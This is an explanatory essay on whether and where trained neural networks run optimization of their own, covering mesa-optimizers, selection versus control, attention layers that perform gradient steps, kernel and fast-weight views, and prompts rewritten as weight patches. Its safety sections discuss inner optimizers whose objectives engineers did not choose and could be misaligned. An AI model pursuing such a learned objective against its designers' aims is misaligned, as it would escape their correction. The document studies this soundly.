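# Where optimization happens in neural networks: weights, activations or context

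## What it means to optimize in weights, activations or context

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets their values. In the usual method, gradient descent, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, sums up the errors in a single number called the loss, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

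$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Training stops after many thousands of steps, and every later prompt runs through the same weights.

Optimization improves a candidate step by step, according to some measure of how good it is. In training, the candidate is a setting of the network's weights. A trained network might also run an optimization process itself while it handles an input, with its weights unchanged. That process would have to happen in its activations, the numbers it computes anew for each input, or in its context, the text it can read when it makes a prediction. Engineers choose the loss that training minimizes, but they don't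 choose the objective of an optimization process that the network learns during training, so AI safety researchers want to know whether such processes exist and where to look for them.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A forward pass, one run from input to output, begins by turning each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the original token vector plus the output of all the layers so far. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this to the vector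 $h_t$ of token $t$:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t^{\ell} + \text{Attn}(h_1^{\ell},\dots,h_t^{\ell}), \qquad h_t^{\ell+1} = \tilde h_t + \text{FFN}(\tilde h_t)$$

The attention part moves information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using three matrices of weights. The formula for all tokens at once is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

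where $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single token $t$ it amounts to a weighted average, $o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$. The coefficient $\alpha_{tj}$ is large when the query of token $t$ has a large dot product with the key of token $j$, and the softmax makes the coefficients positive and has them sum to one. A mask hides later tokens. Each layer runs several such "heads" side by side. People often call the $\alpha$'s "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are activations: the network recomputes them for every input.

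The feedforward part, $\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, works on each token separately. In the original model it expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero, and projected the result back to 512.

A language model writes one token per forward pass, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens but not their queries. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for caching the old keys and values. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes how one pass over the prompt fills the cache, after which each generated token adds one key and value per head at every layer. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, at 0.33 megabytes per token, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces about 33 gigabytes of stored activations. A model can therefore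 carry a great deal from one token to the next without any change to its weights, but each pass is limited to the number of layers the designers chose (96 in GPT-3).

### The inner optimizer

The standard vocabulary for optimization inside a trained network comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent and planning algorithms both qualify. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle, because a human designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

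*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls training the base optimizer and the loss or reward the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), or inner optimizer. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among its own candidates. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn exactly the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one unless the color of the doors changes.

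Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network, described by the algorithm it runs, rather than a small agent inside it. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the goal an ideal observer would infer from behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. On their definition, whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so its outputs alone can never settle the question. Evan Hubinger defended this choice in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast, arguing that it is hard to say how likely training is to produce an optimizer if you don't know what one looks like. He and his colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. Later writers have loosened the term further. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*,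 by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, applies it to a learned process that runs within the forward pass.

Why would training produce such a network at all? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a small model of where the work is cheapest. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of remaining candidates. Training can supply $P$ bits in total. The environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to apply $x$ bits of its own at run time costs $f(x)$ bits of training, and the rest goes into ready-made policies, spread over all $N$ situations. Each situation then gets

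$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$, so using up to $N$ bits of optimization in training to gain one more bit at run time is worthwhile, as long as enough bits remain. When $N$ is small, storing answers works better; tic-tac-toe, for example, needs only a few rules. More varied environments favor optimizing at run time. The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One of them matters a good deal for transformers, because a fixed number of layers limits $x$ even when a larger value would be better.

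### Where it is stored, where it runs, what it aims at

Phrases such as "optimization in the weights" tend to conflate where an algorithm is stored, where it runs, and where its objective is specified. These can be different places within one system.

| Case | Stored in | Runs in | Objective specified in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent during training | the training program | successive versions of the weights | the loss function in that program |
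| Chess engine with a hand-written tree search | the engine's program | a tree of positions in memory | the program |
| Network that fits a line to examples in its prompt | the weights | the activations | the weights (the error measure) and the context (the data) |
| Language model that writes out several itineraries and picks the cheapest | the weights, plus any procedure the prompt spells out | the text, with activations doing each step | the prompt |

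The line-fitting network is harder to classify because its data change with every prompt, but its objective may be fixed in training. If training has built in squared error as the thing to reduce, no choice of examples will make the network reduce a different error. One can prove algebraically that an attention layer can carry out a gradient step on such a problem, but the proof doesn't establish whether the network could adopt a different objective on request. The travel-planning model can adopt a different objective because the prompt states it.

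Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for information about the base objective, which can enter a network through weight updates or through the input while the network runs. They expected the second route to give a different and perhaps less stable result, since a network can model an objective described in its input without adopting it.

### Steps, search and stored answers

In the 2019 definition, "searching" covers both gradient descent, which repeatedly improves one candidate, and tree search, which generates several candidates, evaluates them and selects one. It is clearer to reserve "search" for the second process.

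Selecting takes surprisingly little machinery. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets*, a short online post, points out that an ordinary feedforward layer can pick the larger of two numbers. For scores $a$ and $b$ that are not negative,

$$\max(a,b) = \max(0,\,a-b) + \max(0,\,b)$$

which takes two units and an addition. Arrange such comparisons as a knockout tournament and $k$ layers find the best of $2^k$ scores. This is a thin sort of search, since something else must first produce the options and score them. And a construction that fits in a network need not be one that training finds.

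The main alternative to both processes is a stored heuristic. Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws the distinction with two terms from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimizer works out its answer afresh for each case, while an amortized one uses a mapping from problems to answers that it learned during training. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computing, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. With unlimited computing, the direct optimizer would find the best move, but the amortized one would only reach the best possible summary of its training data, which may not contain that move. Millidge thinks a powerful direct optimizer is hard to build inside a forward pass because the pass has a fixed length and no loops or branching. An inner optimizer spread over several passes, with intermediate results passed on through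 the output tokens, would avoid that limit.

This vocabulary also misses a kind of competence. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, separates selection processes, which can try many options and get feedback on each before they output one, from control processes, which get only one path through the world. Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm. The main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can correct its course but cannot fly the route twice and keep the better attempt. Thermostats and plants are also controllers, and nothing in a plant explicitly represents the target. A chess program is a controller that uses selection internally, because each move it plays in a real game is final, but it chooses that move by comparing many simulated ones.

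Demski complains that Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimization, although things start to look like agents well before they contain a search. The complaint seems fair, and it matters in practice. A model that writes text is in the position of a controller, because every token it emits changes what comes next. Even if we proved that it runs no internal search, it could still be steering towards something. Demski adds that a controller without search could still be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal. The boundary between selection and control is also less sharp than the examples suggest, because a clever search algorithm controls which option it evaluates next. Demski ends the essay by admitting some confusion about the whole distinction.

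Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, doubt that anyone will find a tidy optimizer in a transformer. They compare the network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a tree search and relies on intuitions shaped by years of searching. Their main argument is about space. A forward pass cannot call the same component repeatedly, so a clean algorithm would need near-copies of itself in many layers, and a few steps of tree search would probably play worse than good heuristics that took up the same space in the network. They expect a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, growing gradually from one model generation to the next, rather than a separate module. They also predicted that networks trained on mazes, chess or small packing problems would not repeatedly apply one procedure. One commenter disagreed about the packing problems,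 arguing that the textbook algorithm fits in a network with enough layers.

This is sound advice on what to look for, but if current transformers "already do mesa-optimization", as they write, the label is no longer very informative. They also note that an attention layer might technically count as search because it scans many inputs and reweighs them. It is more useful to ask which process a network runs, on which task, and what the evidence is.

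### A scale of evidence

Claims about inner optimization have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. The essay *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* describes how the idea that GPT models learn from a prompt by gradient descent on their activations became popular, then reports disappointment with two papers on the subject. To judge such claims, it helps to know what each kind of evidence can rule out. A network that draws a path through a maze is a useful example. Hubinger and colleagues observe that, for this task, a general path-finding procedure can take less space to store than a long list of turns.

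The weakest evidence of optimization is that a network's outputs match an optimizer's. A network that finds shortest paths in mazes unlike any in its training data has not memorized those paths, but it may rely on local tricks that happen to work. Hobbhahn and Peigné cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a network with a tree search. With the search switched off, the network still played very well, reaching a rating of 3,055. They say this could mean that the network simulates moves internally or that its heuristics are very good.

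Quantities measured inside the network provide better evidence. A researcher can train a probe, a simple model that takes activations as input, to predict each square's distance from the exit. If the probe works on new mazes, the activations contain this information. But the network might never use it, and a probe with enough capacity might do the calculation itself. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* made a similar distinction about learned gradient descent, separating evidence from matching performance from evidence that a probe recovered the solution of a regression problem more accurately from later layers.

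Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in an activation by intervening on it. In activation patching, they replace the activation with one from another input, such as a maze where a certain corridor is blocked. If the network's path now avoids that corridor, even though it is open in the current maze, then the activation helps cause the choice of path. The test does not show how the network computed any distances the activation encodes, which could come from a good heuristic or from a search.

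Identifying the mechanism closes that gap. This means tracing the calculation through particular heads and layers, and the resulting account should also predict failures. If distances spread by one square per layer, a twelve-layer network should fail on paths much longer than twelve squares. Elhage and colleagues compare this work to recovering source code from a compiled program. They managed it for parts of transformers with at most two layers and no feedforward layers, and reported much less success with feedforward layers. Even a complete account of how the network finds its way to a red door would leave open whether its target was the door or the colour, and answering that takes separate evidence.

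## Rewriting a change of weights as a change of data

A network with fixed weights can't learn from the examples in its prompt by updating those weights, as it would in training. For a linear model, though, changing the data can have exactly the same effect on the loss as changing the weights. A transformer layer is well suited to changing data because all it does is add something to each token's vector. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses this to construct an attention layer that carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context.

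### One gradient step, described twice

A linear model multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to predict a target $y$. Given $N$ examples, the squared-error loss is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

After the step, the error on example $i$ is $(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i$. Moving one bracket gives

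$$(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i \;=\; Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The left side has new weights and the old target, while the right side has the old weights and a new target, $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. The two sides are equal for every example, so the losses are equal too.

Take two examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which both lie on the line $y = 2x$. Start from $W = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The model predicts 0 for everything, its errors are −2 and −4, and the loss is $(4+16)/4 = 5$. The gradient step is

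$$\Delta W = -\tfrac{0.1}{2}\,(-2\cdot 1 - 4\cdot 2) = 0.5$$

With the new weight, the model predicts 0.5 and 1, missing the targets by 1.5 and 3, so the loss is $(2.25+9)/4 = 2.8125$. If we instead keep $W = 0$ and change the targets to $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and $4 - 1 = 3$, the model still predicts 0 for both inputs, misses by the same amounts, and has the same loss. The new targets are residuals, the old targets minus the predictions made with the new weight.

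The updated model predicts $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ at $x = 3$. In the version with changed data, $W$ is still 0 and predicts 0 everywhere, so the prediction has to come from the data. We add the new input to the data with a placeholder target of 0 and change that target by the same rule. The target becomes $0 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1.5$, and reversing its sign gives the prediction.

The rearrangement holds for any $\Delta W$, including one that makes the model worse. Gradient descent only provides the formula for $\Delta W$, which is a sum of products of vectors, the kind of sum that attention computes.

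### An attention layer that takes the step

Von Oswald and colleagues depart from the standard transformer in one respect: they drop the softmax. The result is linear attention, which adds $P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_j)$ to token $j$, where $P$ is one more matrix of weights. They also assume that each token holds an input and its target side by side, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. Their Proposition 1 states that suitable matrices make this layer turn every $(x_j, y_j)$ into $(x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j)$. The proof consists of the matrices themselves:

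$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}I$$

The key and the query copy the input and discard the target. The value is $W_0x_i - y_i$, the error that the starting model $W_0$ makes on example $i$. Attention multiplies each error by the dot product of that example's input with the current token's input, and adds up the results:

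$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

In the example, $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta/N = 0.05$. The keys are 1 and 2, and the values are −2 and −4.

| Token | What the layer adds to the target | Token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.05 × (−2·1 − 4·2) = −0.5 | (1, 1.5) |
| (2, 4) | 0.05 × (−2·2 − 4·4) = −1 | (2, 3) |
| Query (3, 0) | 0.05 × (−2·3 − 4·6) = −1.5 | (3, −1.5) |

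The layer computes what $\Delta W$ would do to each token without computing $\Delta W$ separately. A later projection can reverse the sign of −1.5.

In general, the query token has to start with $-W_0x$ in its target slot, which is 0 here. Only the examples should supply keys and values, though this makes no difference when $W_0 = 0$, because the query's own value is then zero. Each example also has to attend to all the others. With the causal mask of an ordinary language model, the first token could not attend to the second, and its target would fall to 1.9 instead of 1.5. With a single layer, this doesn't change the prediction, because the query comes last and attends to every example.

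The matrices are not unique, because only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^TW_Q$ matter and a constant factor can move from one to the other. The learning rate is part of those products, so training can tune it like any other weight. Text doesn't come with each input and its target paired in one vector, but von Oswald and colleagues prove that an earlier attention layer can pair them by using position information to copy each target into the token before it. Whether training finds such weights has to be tested by experiment.

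### The same prediction as a sum over examples

Putting the formula for $\Delta W$ into the prediction gives

$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x = W_0x + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon_i\,(x_i\cdot x),\qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{\eta}{N}(y_i - W_0x_i)$$

This is the dual form of the trained layer. Each example contributes its scaled error, weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. In the running example, the scaled errors are 0.1 and 0.2, the similarities to $x = 3$ are $1\cdot 3 = 3$ and $2\cdot 3 = 6$, and the prediction is $0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5$.

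The idea is much older than transformers. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, studied pattern recognition with "potential functions", which measure the influence of each training example on the points around it. They proved that the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, was a special case of their method. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the dual form to that work and say plainly that none of their mathematics is new. They applied it to whole training runs of modern networks. Any linear layer trained by gradient descent ends up with the weights

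$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, x_t^{T}$$

where $x_t$ is an input the layer received during training and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error signal that came back, times the learning rate. $T$ counts every example in every batch. The layer's output on a test input is therefore exactly $W_0x$ plus linear attention over its entire training history. This holds even for a layer deep inside a nonlinear network, because the sum uses the inputs and error signals that actually occurred.

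Irie and colleagues recorded such histories. One of their networks had two hidden layers and learned to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 97% accuracy. It was trained for 3,000 updates on batches of 128 images, so each layer's history held 384,000 pairs. For each test image, they added up its similarities to the training examples of each digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total was the right one 75% of the time at the first layer and 85% at the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the largest total at the last layer matched its answer 60% of the time. The match is imperfect at least partly because the totals include only the similarities $x_t\cdot x$, while the network's output also depends on the error signals.

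They also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, after which its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, every digit example is still in the sum, and what is usually called forgetting comes from the clothing examples added to it. Removing those terms would restore exactly the weights the network had before it saw any clothing. This is impractical for a large model because the storage grows with every training example, and researchers can't reconstruct a finished model's training history if they didn't record it. The list of similarities also doesn't explain how the layers turn the examples they combine into a sensible answer.

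### Kernels, and softmax attention as a kernel smoother

In the dual form, inputs appear only inside dot products, so one can replace $x_i\cdot x$ with another measure of similarity, $k(x_i, x)$. If this function equals a dot product $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$ between transformed inputs, it is a kernel, and the model is linear in $\phi(x)$. $\phi$ can be very complicated, because only $k$ has to be computed. This substitution is called the "kernel trick". Isabelle Guyon recalled in KDnuggets' *Data Mining History* (2016) that she proposed borrowing it from the potential-function algorithm and using it in what became the support vector machine, a leading classifier before deep learning.

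In a transformer, a feedforward layer can supply the transformation. If it turns $x$ into $m(x)$ before the attention layer runs, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues takes a gradient step on a model that is linear in $m(x)$, with the kernel $m(x_i)\cdot m(x)$. The model can then fit nonlinear functions of $x$, but the step changes only the linear model's weights, not $m$.

Statisticians have long used kernels in a simpler way. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, from 1964, predicts a weighted average of the known targets:

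$$\hat y(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x_i,x)\,y_i}{\sum_j k(x_j,x)}$$

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, whose bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far an example's influence reaches. With $\sigma = 1$, the inputs 1 and 2 have similarities of 0.135 and 0.607 to $x = 3$, and the prediction is 3.64. As an average of 2 and 4, it can never rise above 4, although the line through the data reaches 6. The gradient step has no denominator and so is not an average. Von Oswald and colleagues call both of them kernel smoothing, which blurs this difference. (The formula in their appendix also leaves out the factor $\eta/N$, without which the example would give 30 instead of 1.5.)

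The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes Nadaraya–Watson regression as an early precursor of attention. Softmax attention has the same form, with $e^{k_i\cdot q}$ as the similarity. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) gives the factorization that connects it to the Gaussian kernel:

$$e^{k_i\cdot q} = e^{\lVert k_i\rVert^2/2}\; e^{\lVert q\rVert^2/2}\; e^{-\lVert k_i-q\rVert^2/2}$$

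The factor for the query appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The factor for the key cancels only if all keys have the same length. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that when keys and queries have length one, softmax attention is exactly Gaussian kernel smoothing with a bandwidth equal to the square root of the softmax temperature. In the running example the keys are 1 and 2, so the longer key gets extra weight. The softmax of the scores 3 and 6 is 0.047 and 0.953, which gives a prediction of 3.91 rather than 3.64.

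A classical smoother uses a preset measure of distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that attention learns its measure of similarity, using the targets as well as the inputs. Attention can also learn how narrow a window to use. In the worked example, doubling the scores from 3 and 6 to 6 and 12 raises the weight on the nearer example from 0.953 to 0.998. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) contrasts this with linear attention, where the same doubling leaves the ratio between the scores unchanged. Linear attention therefore has no window to adjust, which makes it well suited to fitting straight lines but poor at picking out one nearby example.

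### Fast weights: the same sum in another order

Linear attention compares the query with each key, multiplies each value by the result, and adds. Since matrix multiplication is associative, the layer can also combine keys with values first and bring in the query at the end:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)q = Sq$$

If the values are the scaled errors 0.1 and 0.2, then $S = 0.1\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 2 = 0.5$ and $Sq = 0.5\times 3 = 1.5$. The matrix $S$ is $\Delta W$. The layer can process the examples one at a time, updating $S$ by $S_i = S_{i-1} + v_ik_i^T$ and then discarding each example.

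Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in the early 1990s. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), a slow network learns by gradient descent, and its outputs change the weights of a second, fast network while the input is still arriving. In one version, each weight change is the product of two outputs of the slow network, one for each end of the connection, so the matrix of changes has the form $v k^T$. In a small memory task, the fast network had to switch on its output when event B occurred for the first time since the last event A, however long the gap, and the system learned this within 800 time steps. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) presents the design as an alternative to recurrent networks, which hold their memory in the activity of units. A network has many more connections than units, so storing information in the connections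 could be efficient.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, later showed that linear attention in transformers is the same system, apart from normalization. The reordering doesn't work directly with softmax attention, because $e^{k\cdot q}$ would have to split into $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$, and the $\phi$ that does this exactly has infinitely many components. Linear transformers use a finite $\phi$, so they compute a different similarity from the softmax. They accumulate $\sum_i v_i\phi(k_i)^T$ for the numerator of the attention output and $\sum_i\phi(k_i)$ for the denominator.

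The two orders of calculation give the same answer but use different amounts of memory. The cache of keys and values grows with the context, while $S$ stays the same size. This fixed size limits how many values $S can store separately. Schlag and colleagues point out that at most $d$ keys with $d$ components can be mutually orthogonal, and beyond that number the stored values start to mix. Their remedy, the delta rule, overwrites old associations instead of only adding new ones. The keys in the running example have a single component, so the values mix completely, and a query of 1 returns 0.5 although the value stored with that key was 0.1. This mixing is an error when looking up a stored item, but regression requires it because all the examples contribute evidence to one slope.

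The matrix $S$ is different for every input, so it belongs with the activations, even though the layer applies it just as it would apply weights. Every linear attention layer writes some matrix $\sum_i v_ik_i^T$ that could be described as a change of weights, so the form of the sum is not evidence of optimization. If we reverse the sign of $P$ in the construction, for example, the layer still writes a change of weights, now −0.5, but the loss rises from 5 to 7.81. To establish that a layer is optimizing, one has to show that the values contain errors on the examples and that the change reduces them.

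### Where exactness ends

Two gradient steps take two layers. After the first layer, the tokens are $(1, 1.5)$, $(2, 3)$ and $(3, -1.5)$. A second layer with the same matrices uses the residuals as targets and changes the query's second entry to −2.625. This is the negative of the prediction from ordinary gradient descent, whose second step raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.875, giving $0.875\times 3 = 2.625$. In the same way, $K$ layers can carry out $K$ steps for any $K$.

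A single linear attention layer cannot take two gradient steps at once. Its output multiplies three token vectors (a value, a key and a query), while the second step contains terms that multiply five, such as $y_j\,(x_j\cdot x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x)$. When layers are stacked, the mask also affects the result. If the first token cannot read the second, it enters the second layer as 1.9, and the final prediction becomes 2.685. The dual form still holds over more steps, but it needs a separate error signal for each example at each step. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore consider kernel smoothing too limited a description of deep transformers, since it fits one layer but leaves out the repeated correction of residuals.

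For a nonlinear model, subtracting the change in each prediction from its target still gives matching losses, because squared error depends only on the difference between prediction and target. But the match is now trivial, since the change in a prediction is no longer $\Delta W x$ and can't be computed from a fixed sum over dot products of inputs. Take the model $f(x) = w^2x$ with $w = 1$, and the same data and learning rate. One gradient step raises $w$ to 1.5, and the prediction at $x = 3$ goes from 3 to 6.75. Treating the model as linear around $w = 1$ gives 6 instead. The gap shrinks with smaller steps, and Irie and colleagues credit a general approximate result of this kind for whole networks to a 2020 paper by Pedro Domingos. The equivalence is exact for each linear layer by itself, but not for the whole network.

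### Gradient descent on functions

There is an extension to nonlinear functions that remains exact, provided that the nonlinearity sits in the kernel. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, apply gradient descent to the predicted function itself. Starting from $f_0 = 0$, each step is

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r_\ell\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i,x)$$

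where $r_\ell$ is the step size. The step adds one copy of the kernel centred on each example, scaled by that example's current residual. They prove that an attention layer whose similarity score is $k(x_i, x)$ carries out one such step, for any kernel, and that successive layers carry out successive steps. The tokens hold the residuals, as before. With the dot product as the kernel, the formula reduces to ordinary gradient descent on a linear model.

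The choice of kernel strongly affects predictions away from the data. With the dot product and many layers, the prediction at $x = 3$ in the running example approaches 6. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, it approaches 2.58, even though the limiting function passes through both $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. The two stacks receive the same examples and reduce the same squared error, but they extrapolate differently because they use different similarity measures. The similarity measure comes from the architecture and the weights, and no example in the prompt can change it. Cheng and colleagues also show that if the targets come from a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at two points are correlated according to a kernel), attention with that same kernel approaches the best possible prediction as the number of layers grows.

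This result doesn't quite cover softmax attention. The score $e^{k_i\cdot q}$ is a kernel, but the softmax divides it by the sum of all the scores. In the formula of Cheng and colleagues, this multiplies the step by $1/\sum_j k(x_j,x)$, which varies with $x$. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, call this a context-adaptive learning rate. The step is smaller for a query with many examples close by. The name is fair, but it stretches the idea of a gradient step, because an ordinary step uses one learning rate for the whole function, while a softmax layer matches a step of a different size for each query.

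Von Oswald and colleagues try another way around the softmax, subtracting one attention head from another. For small scores, $e^s \approx 1+s$, so the softmax weights are roughly the linear ones plus an unwanted constant. A second head with scores of the opposite sign has the same constant, so the subtraction removes it. This is also only approximate, and it depends on the data. If the heads attend only to the examples, each head's weights sum to one, so their difference sums to zero, whereas the gradient step's weights in the running example, 3 and 6, sum to 9. The correction works when the example inputs average about zero, which is roughly true of their experiments, where the inputs were drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1.

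Dragutinović and colleagues were interested in classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy, the same loss that trains language models. Their derivation turns up an ambiguity. A model with $W_0 = 0$ gives each of $C$ classes the probability $1/C$, so its error on an example is $y_i - 1/C$, where $y_i$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The constant $1/C$ shifts the scores of all classes equally, and the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, ignores such a shift. What remains is

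$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

This is the same sum that one step on squared error produces from the same starting point. A single attention layer that computes it is taking a gradient step on both squared error and cross-entropy, and the two cases differ only in what happens to the layer's output afterwards. The updates differ from the second step, where the residual is $y_i - Wx_i$ for squared error and $y_i - \text{softmax}(Wx_i)$ for cross-entropy. So the attention weights of a one-step learner don't determine which loss it is minimizing.

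## Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

The gradient-step construction needs linear attention and a prompt made of paired examples, but ordinary language models use softmax attention, and most prompts contain no examples. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that even in these models one can delete the prompt, add a simple matrix to a transformer block's feedforward weights, and get exactly the same output for the current token. Their short proof assumes almost nothing about the network, which makes the result very general but also limits what we can conclude from it about learning.

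### Moving the prompt into a matrix

Consider a query token $x$ that follows some context $C$. Let $a_C$ be the vector that the attention part passes on for $x$ when it can read the context, and $a$ the vector it passes on for $x$ alone. The feedforward part starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$, so it computes $Wa_C$ with the context and $Wa$ without it. To make up for the missing context, we need a matrix $\Delta W$ with

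$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = W a_C$$

or, equivalently, $\Delta W\,a = W(a_C - a)$. As long as $a$ is not zero, this one works:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the weight change by $a$ puts $a^Ta = \lVert a\rVert^2$ in the numerator, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a_C-a)$. The rest of the block then receives the same input as before, so it produces the same output whatever operations it performs.

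This implicit weight patch has rank one, so multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of $W(a_C-a)$. It has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $a$. Adding any matrix that sends $a$ to zero gives another patch with the same effect on $a$, but Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs has the smallest sum of squared entries.

Suppose that $W$ doubles the first component of a vector and triples the second, and that the context affects three queries as follows:

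| Query | $a$ (no context) | $a_C$ (with context) | Patch $\Delta W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ |

For query 1, the context adds (0, 1) to the attention output. $W$ turns this into (0, 3), and the patch puts the 3 in the weight entry that multiplies the first component of $a$. The patched layer maps (1, 0) to (2, 3), the same output the original layer gives for (1, 1). The patch for query 2 works the same way.

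The sum of these two patches works for both queries, because each patch has no effect on the other query's vector. It fails on query 3. The context doesn't change that query, so the right result is (2, 3), but the combined patch gives (4, 6). No other matrix would work for all three queries, because a matrix's effect on (1, 0) and (0, 1) determines all four of its entries, so any matrix that is right for queries 1 and 2 must be wrong for query 3. A patch that also changed the layer's bias could get all three right, but it would fail on a fourth query that the context leaves at (2, 1). Dherin and colleagues likewise suggest that, for transformer blocks in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly.

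### From one block to current models

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feedforward part and joins the residual stream directly. Patching $W$ doesn't restore the difference $a_C - a$ on that path, so Dherin and colleagues add it to the bias at the end of the feedforward part. They then extend the result to a stack of blocks by induction. If the patched first block outputs the right vector, the second block receives the right input, and the same argument applies to it. The vectors in the upper layers therefore reflect the context even though its tokens are gone.

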